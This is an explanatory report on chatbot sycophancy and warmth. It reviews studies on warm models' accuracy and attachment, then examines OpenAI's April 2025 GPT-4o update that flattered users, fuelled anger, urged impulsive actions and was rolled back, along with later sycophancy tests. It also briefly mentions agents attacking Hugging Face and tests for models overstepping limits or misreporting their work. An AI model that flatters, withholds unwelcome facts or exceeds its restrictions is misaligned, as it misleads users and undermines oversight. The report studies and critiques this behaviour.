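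The warmer models gave wrong answers more often than the original models on all four sets of questions. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average was 7.4 points, though the paper's summary highlights a range of 10 to 30. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user also mentioned feeling sad, and was about 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question.

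To check whether the training itself was to blame, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals, or better. The warm models kept most of their general knowledge and mathematical skill and refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer that ran only the usual benchmarks would probably have missed the damage.

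Instructing models to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training them to be warm. An earlier version of the same work, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports that a system prompt raised errors by as much as 14 points in one model when the user held a false belief, but that results varied between models and tasks.

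Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone did no extra harm when the reply endorsed the same thing. Ibrahim and colleagues changed the tone in training and found that the content changed too. A plausible explanation is that warm human writing often softens the truth, so a model that learns warmth also learns to soften the truth. The link may not be inevitable. Ibrahim and colleagues trained for warmth alone, whereas a company can reward accuracy at the same time, and the honest café reply shows that a sentence can be both kind and true. Still, a developer that makes its model friendlier because users asked for it should retest the model's honesty, preferably with users who sound sad.

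### Four weeks of daily conversation

An experiment that lasts an hour can't show whether people would still like the same chatbot a month later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how hard the chatbot tried to form a relationship by using a steering vector, a pattern that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. They set the behaviour to five strengths, from cold and formal to intensely friendly. The friendly versions joked, showed interest in the person and claimed to have feelings and experiences of their own.

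After every conversation, people rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging over time and the cold ones more so. They rated the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

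Attachment developed differently. Each week the researchers asked people how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness grew in all groups, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. People who had used those versions also rated themselves about 6 points out of 100 more likely to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between "liking", the pleasure something gives, and "wanting", the urge to have more of it. In about 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern.

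The friendlier versions did not measurably improve or harm the average person's wellbeing. After a month, the two groups' emotional health differed by at most 0.05 standard deviations, which is very small. The case against the friendlier versions is that people became attached to something that didn't make them better off, and spent time on it that they could have spent in other ways.

OpenAI and MIT ran a trial to test whether the amount of use matters. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. In the best-known result, people who used it for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and more inclined to compulsive use, and spent less time with other people. This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't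 assign anyone to use it for longer. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes the simplest alternative explanation. But somebody whose month went badly, perhaps because of a break-up, could have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for the same reason.

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked. With time spent held constant, people in both voice groups ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Those who discussed personal subjects were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent. Most of these differences were under a tenth of a point on scales of four or five points.

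Even these results are less reliable than the random assignment suggests. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, 5.6 with the neutral one and 4.4 with text, so the form of the chatbot affected how long people used it. An analysis that holds time constant therefore no longer compares the groups as they were randomly assigned, and it leaves out any harm the expressive voice did by keeping people talking. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the small overall fall in loneliness could have been due to the season.

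The trial therefore gives a developer some reason to look closely at its heaviest users, but it doesn't show that an extra ten minutes a day does harm. To test that, researchers would have to vary how long people use a chatbot, for example by offering a daily limit to some users but not others, and then compare the groups.

### Flattery that people reject

Making a model warmer doesn't always make people like it more. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants liked the friendliest version less than the moderate one and became less attached to it. Raters in the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues usually preferred a correction with an explanation to a convincing falsehood. Some of the Reddit users described earlier noticed ChatGPT flattering them and resented it.

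These results mean that users will rate down the crudest flattery, but a developer that relies on ratings won't necessarily end up with an honest model. If people like a moderate amount of flattery best, a developer that follows their ratings will settle on a moderate amount. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 sits at 0.28 on their scale, where 0 is their unmodified model and 1 is the friendliest version. Engagement and attachment peaked at 0.5, so a developer could still gain popularity by making its model friendlier.

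People also have to notice flattery before they can reject it, and many of Cheng and colleagues' participants mistook it for fairness. The users most likely to complain about flattery may therefore be the ones it harms least.

### The charge of paternalism

One objection to all this is that if people rate a chatbot highly, trust it and want to come back, it is unclear what entitles a researcher or a company to decide that they are wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they side with the considered self, but a person's later regrets aren't always wiser than their earlier choices. Someone is entitled to spend an evening with a pirate persona, and if they say the next day that they should have been tidying the kitchen, they may be repeating what they think a sensible adult would say.

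Researchers' measures involve value judgements too. Cheng and colleagues count willingness to repair a relationship as a good outcome. That is usually right, but not for a woman whose partner bullies her. Many people with plenty of friends think attachment to a chatbot sounds unhealthy. A company that overrides its users' wishes also has its own interests. If it wants to retire an expensive model, it is convenient for the company to believe that it knows what is good for its users.

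Asking people what they want after they have thought about it doesn't solve the problem either, because using a chatbot can change what they want. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot changed how much companionship people wanted from AI in future. A developer could ask people before that month, when they lack the experience, or afterwards, when its own product has influenced their answer, and neither answer is obviously their real preference.

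The objection is strongest against limits on how people spend their time and with whom. If an adult knows that a chatbot is a program and enjoys talking to it anyway, that choice deserves respect even if the researchers' scales show no benefit. A developer would need much better evidence than anyone has produced so far to justify making the chatbot colder for that person's own good.

The charge of paternalism is much weaker against honesty. The man with the café wants a business that survives, and the flattering reply works against that while seeming to help. A chatbot that mentions January doesn't overrule him, because he can still sign the lease. A chatbot that leaves January out is arguably more paternalistic, since it decides for him that he would rather not know. The same is true for the participants who asked for a fair opinion and mistook flattery for one.

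The hard cases involve people who knowingly ask only for encouragement. Someone who has signed a lease and opens their business tomorrow may reasonably want a kind word tonight, and an honest friend would probably give it without claiming that the business's figures are sound. Developers can resolve much of the dispute about paternalism by asking whether the user knows what the reply leaves out.

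A developer also can't avoid the issue by following the data, because it has to choose which data to follow. Training on thumbs-up gives weight to what people want in the seconds after a reply, while training on ratings from a month later gives weight to different wishes of the same people. The company should at least make that choice deliberately.

### Better questions to ask users

The simplest remedy is to ask people later. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a developer that waited until the twentieth session would have seen the relationship-seeking versions lead by 4 points instead of 11. That reflects what people liked more accurately, but it would have led to the same decision. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the lead would have vanished after about eleven more sessions, so the developer would have had to wait more than six weeks.

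Delaying the rating helps only if people learn something in the meantime. In the rated Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, ratings reflected harm that users had noticed, but not false beliefs that they still held. The man with the café would give the same rating after a week as after a minute, and someone whose false belief is never tested may never revise the rating.

Another remedy is to ask for a considered judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they meant to spend and comparing this with how long they spent. In the earlier example, a person who wanted five items and used eight has an excess of three. The excess equals p/(1 − p), so p is 0.75. The developer can also survey people after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction falls as sessions get longer, moreishness is a likely cause. The aim shouldn't be to reduce regret to zero,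 because people who never use the product have none. The paper derives these proposals from a mathematical model and doesn't test them on users. They would also miss cases like the man with the café, who spent as long as he meant to and left satisfied.

Developers can also change the reward model's prompt. The 2023 study placed a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed, and then had Claude 2's reward model score the replies. The replies it picked were consistently less sycophantic than those it picked without the exchange. Of all these remedies, this one has the most direct experimental support, and it takes little effort. But it didn't eliminate sycophancy. A judge that always picked the truthful reply still did much better on the hardest misconceptions, because the added exchange doesn't give the reward model the knowledge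 to identify which replies are true.

Wellbeing measures have a different weakness, which is that psychologists have validated them for describing how a person is doing, not for choosing between two versions of a chatbot. Both month-long trials used some of the validated questionnaires on loneliness, depression and general wellbeing. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendly and cold versions differed clearly in how attached people became, but the wellbeing scores didn't distinguish between the two. A developer that relied on those scores would have concluded that it didn't matter which version it released. Wellbeing scores are still worth collecting as a check for large harms, especially among heavy users.

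None of these studies has tested whether any of these remedies would give a developer a chatbot that serves people better. A company could test this by training two models from the same starting point, one on ratings that users give immediately and the other on ratings that similar users give a month later. It would then randomly assign new users to the two models, follow them for several months, and ask what they did on the chatbot's advice and how it turned out.

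## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, when the evidence disagreed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people so heavily that the company began to withdraw it four days later. The update had done well in evaluations and A/B tests, but some staff who had talked to it thought something was wrong. OpenAI relied on the test results, which barely measured flattery.

Two of the three main accounts are OpenAI's own. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a short post from the week of the rollback, and a longer post of 2 May describes the company's review process. The third is a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. It matters which account a detail comes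 from, because OpenAI had reason to present the episode as an honest oversight and employees may remember their doubts as clearer than they were.

### How OpenAI made and chose the update

By April 2025, OpenAI paid close attention to how many people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that tracking usage had been controversial when it began in early 2023, because colleagues didn't see why usage mattered.

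Turley oversaw the April update. According to the Times investigation, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, and tried those on some users in A/B tests. A version that staff called HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. Choosing a version this way favours whatever users like, which may include flattery. Testing many variants on a public leaderboard has a similar effect.

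OpenAI says the update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It doesn't explain what that signal measured.

A new reward can have this effect even if the old reward stays the same, because it reduces the old reward's share of the total score. In the earlier café example, giving more weight to user liking was enough to put the flattering reply ahead.

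The three accounts explain the failure slightly differently. In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined HH concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In its 2 May post, OpenAI more cautiously called its explanation an early assessment and added that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. All three put at least some of the blame on user feedback. But neither of OpenAI's posts compares the update with the same update trained without the thumbs signal, which would settle whether that signal was to blame.

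OpenAI also had a much larger source of feedback than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, by ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal report about how the company trained GPT-4o. ChatGPT asked users millions of times a day to choose between two replies, and OpenAI used those choices as a training signal. People involved called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily on such signals scored little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, so people could like a model more even if it wasn't noticeably smarter.

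### What OpenAI knew before the launch

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the vibe check. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had felt off to them because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI describes a vaguer warning, with some expert testers saying the model felt slightly off. It says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI may mean only that sycophancy wasn't on the list of things testers had to check. But if the employees' account is right, the team had identified sycophancy as the problem before the launch. OpenAI acknowledges it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o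 for a while.

Describing the problem as one of tone probably made it easier to dismiss. A manager can reasonably treat a complaint about gushing replies as a difference of taste, especially if users seem to enjoy such replies. It would have been harder to overrule testers who reported that HH praised bad plans.

The table combines the three accounts.

| Evidence | What it suggested | Could it have detected sycophancy? |
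|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good results, including on behaviour | Hardly, because none specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | HH was among the highest scorers | Hardly, because they mostly tested for misuse by malicious users |
| Users' preferences in A/B tests | Users preferred HH's replies | No, because users may also prefer flattery |
| Return rates in A/B tests | Users were more likely to come back daily | No, because flattery gives people little reason to leave |
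| Hands-on testing | HH felt off to some testers | Yes, if testers looked for it and described it clearly |
| Complaints after the launch | HH was absurdly flattering | Yes, but only after the public had the model |

The first four rows all favoured HH, but none of them was good evidence about sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, so a test was feasible.

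OpenAI's managers had to decide whether to hold back an update that had good results but had drawn what the company calls "subjective flags" from its testers. They launched it because users in the A/B tests had responded well, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was putting evaluations and A/B tests ahead of the vibe checks. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't mean vibe checks should always take priority. If the dispute had been about whether HH was better at algebra, the test scores would have deserved more weight than testers' impressions.

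### How much the warning was worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change the probability that a model is sycophantic. Let S mean that the model is sycophantic, and let E be the evidence:

P(S given E) = P(E given S) × P(S) / [P(E given S) × P(S) + P(E given not S) × P(not S)]

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose one update in ten is sycophantic, so the probability before any testing is 10%. Suppose also that 80% of updates do well in A/B tests, and that this is true of sycophantic and honest ones alike. After a good result, the probability is

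(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.10

The good result hasn't changed the probability that the new version is sycophantic, though it may be excellent evidence that the version isn't slow, rude or broken.

Now suppose that testers raise a warning about 60% of sycophantic updates and 10% of the others. After a warning, the probability is

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.40

One vague warning has raised the estimated risk from 10% to 40%, and the good A/B result can't lower it because the warning is the only evidence on this question. A manager who sees several good numbers and one warning may wrongly feel that the numbers outweigh it.

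If users like flattery, the good result is actually a reason to worry more. Suppose 90% of sycophantic updates do well in A/B tests, compared with 60% of the others. A good result then raises the probability of sycophancy from 10% to 14%, and a warning on top of that raises it to 50%. (This assumes that, among sycophantic updates, the ones users like best are no more or less likely to get a warning, and that the same is true among the others.)

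However, if testers object to 40% of sound updates instead of 10%, a warning raises the probability only from 10% to 14%, and OpenAI's choice looks much more reasonable. An outsider can't tell how bad the decision was at the time without knowing how often OpenAI's testers raise false alarms.

Even a 40% risk that an update is sycophantic doesn't mean a developer should abandon it. But launching at once is better than waiting a week only if delaying a sound update does more than two thirds as much harm as releasing a sycophantic one. That seems unlikely for a product with 500 million weekly users.

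The developer could use the week to test for the fault the testers suspect, for example by counting how often HH and the existing model praise obviously bad plans. Suppose such a test correctly identifies 90% of sycophantic models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. A bad result would raise the probability that HH is sycophantic from 40% to 86%, and a good one would lower it to 7%, so either would make the decision much easier.

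### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and completed it the next day. Altman announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle. It later admitted that it hadn't announced the change proactively or put enough detail in its release notes.

Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively and calling them geniuses. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one user made fun of this by proposing a café that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. OpenAI also listed more serious faults, saying the update validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

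OpenAI's published rules already forbade sycophancy. The Model Spec, as quoted by Fortune, says the assistant is there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the flattery. On Monday, 28 April, it began returning everyone to an earlier version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Changing the system prompt was quicker, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts have a more limited effect on a model's replies than changes in training.

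Most people may have gone on liking HH after the launch, as users in the A/B tests had, or not noticed any difference. The Times reporters attribute the public's hatred of it to OpenAI's "most vocal users", and neither of the company's posts gives ratings from after the launch. The complaints were valuable because people described what the model did, and anyone could check by asking it about a ridiculous café. OpenAI could decide that HH shouldn't behave that way without showing that most users disliked it.

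### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced responses". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was GG, a version from late March. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and those updates included GG. OpenAI didn't want to restore an earlier version because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding.

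The rollback therefore removed the most obvious flattery and left a milder form in place. This can easily happen when a developer compares each new version only with the one before. Suppose a model praises 10% of bad plans, and each of five updates raises that share by 2 percentage points. No single update would seem alarming, but the model would end up praising 20% of bad plans. To catch this, a developer has to keep comparing new versions with an old one, or set a fixed limit.

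There had also been a warning in March, when Altman and other leaders received a rush of emails from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. These users believed that it understood them as no person had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails, and Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the Times that they brought the behaviour to the company's attention. A thumbs-up from the same people would have counted in the model's favour, so somebody had to read what they wrote to recognise the problem.

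The Times uncovered nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so it can't by itself explain conversations that went on through the spring and summer, when GG was the default for much of that time. A collection of cases also can't show how common such crises were, or whether those people would have become ill without ChatGPT.

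Several families blame the chatbot for a relative's death. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, and the company acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. By June 2026, OpenAI faced at least 18 related lawsuits in a coordinated California proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Florida had also become the first US state to sue, alleging that OpenAI had concealed serious safety risks. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more state attorneys general announced lawsuits on 14 October. These are allegations, and they go well beyond the April update.

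### Sycophancy tests after April

OpenAI's most specific promise was to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It published results when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. In offline evaluations using messages that could provoke a bad response, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's main chat model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better).

The improvement is large, but OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training. The model may therefore partly have learned to avoid whatever the scorer detects as flattery. For example, it might stop calling plans brilliant but still leave out January. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same scoring method for the reward and the test.

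OpenAI also measured sycophancy during early A/B tests, using a random sample of replies to real users. Sycophancy was 69% less prevalent with GPT-5's main model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less among paying users. This is much better evidence than a report that users liked the model, because it measures the trait itself. But OpenAI gives only the relative reductions, so the 69% figure could mean a fall from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%.

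More recent system cards give less information about sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) has no score for it. The safety, health and factual accuracy results in *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which covers newer default models for ChatGPT, don't include one either. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy without publishing the scores, but outsiders can't follow the trend.

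These cards do report on emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a new set of tests for it, created by October 2025. By 2026, the company was simulating long conversations in which a difficult user reacts to what the model writes, and measuring the share of the model's messages that complied with OpenAI's policies. On emotional reliance, OpenAI reports 95.2% for GPT-5.2 Instant and 99.2% for GPT-5.3 Instant. Such conversations can expose problems that a single reply would hide. But emotional reliance is a different fault from sycophancy, which could lead the man with the café to lose his savings even if he felt no attachment to the chatbot.

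Independent evidence is thin and partly contradictory. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a comparison by psychiatrists at Stanford and Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families. The comparison found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns over a long conversation. A laboratory at MIT also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, but weaker when users said they felt addicted to chatbots. Both studies tested how the models respond to people in distress, which is only part of the problem with flattery.

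When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. But *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*, a table on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, gives GPT-5.2 a sycophancy rate of 53 and GPT-4o only 34. The table deserves little weight, because its title suggests a sample of just 100 and the site gives little detail about the method. Its GPT-4o may also not be the model people complained about, since the fixed versions OpenAI offered to programmers were older than GG and HH.

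### Other promises

OpenAI had also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. The clearest sign that it formally changed its process is in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that could block wider use of Astra models, even inside the company, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and it realised how capable Astra might be at hacking. The published alignment results include whether the model oversteps restrictions and whether it makes false claims about its work. These tests treat behaviour as seriously as OpenAI promised, but the company introduced them because of the danger from autonomous agents, not flattery.

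Two of the chat releases show how OpenAI now handles conflicting evidence. In offline tests, GPT-5.3 Instant handled conversations about self-harm worse than GPT-5.2 Instant. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse on simulated self-harm conversations than the model it replaced, by a statistically significant margin. In both cases, experiments with live users showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI launched the models and said it would keep monitoring them and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

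Live results had again reassured OpenAI when another test showed a possible problem. The decision was easier to defend than the one in April 2025, because this time OpenAI looked for harmful responses directly instead of asking whether users liked the model. It had also made the offline tests deliberately hard, so they don't show how often a fault occurs in ordinary use. However, live experiments can miss changes in how a model handles rare conversations. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns self-harm, and the share of these that the model handles badly rises from 5% to 8%. In 100,000 conversations with each version, a developer would expect five bad ones from the old model and eight from the new, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI doesn't say in either card how many such conversations it examined.

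OpenAI also anticipates problems by estimating, before release, how often a model will break its policies in real use. It bases these estimates on conversations that resemble real traffic, as described in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company says that its earlier estimates could predict very significant increases in bad responses. The method should therefore help prevent another HH, but it might still miss a gradual drift over several versions.

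It is harder to tell what became of the opt-in "alpha" phase, in which users would try a model and give direct feedback before its launch. OpenAI promised this only "in some cases", and the card for GPT-5.3 Instant mentions online experiments but no alpha phase. Volunteers could describe what bothered them in more detail than a thumbs-down allows, but they would probably be enthusiasts, no more typical of the public than the people who already post complaints.

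OpenAI now communicates more about small updates. It announced the August changes in a dedicated post, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), and its *Deployment safety* page, which lists its system cards, includes separate entries for model updates in October 2026. Users who know that a model has changed can look for differences, but they still depend on the company to say which traits it tested.

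### Five percent more daily users

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

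OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals. That aim is compatible with the memo's target, because a developer could gain daily users by making its chatbot faster or more accurate.

But HH had also made people more likely to come back each day. A Wall Street Journal report reproduced by Low (2025) suggests that training on user feedback had a large effect. One person who had worked on GPT-4o described the increase in daily users as a "wow" bump. According to the report, Altman believed by December that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it.

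Whether he was right depends on how OpenAI checks that engagement is healthy. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Losing all of them would have little effect on whether OpenAI met a target for total daily users. Tests for emotional reliance and mental health crises may protect some of these people, but the tests would probably not detect a problem if the man with the café came back cheerfully every morning to ask what else to put on the menu.
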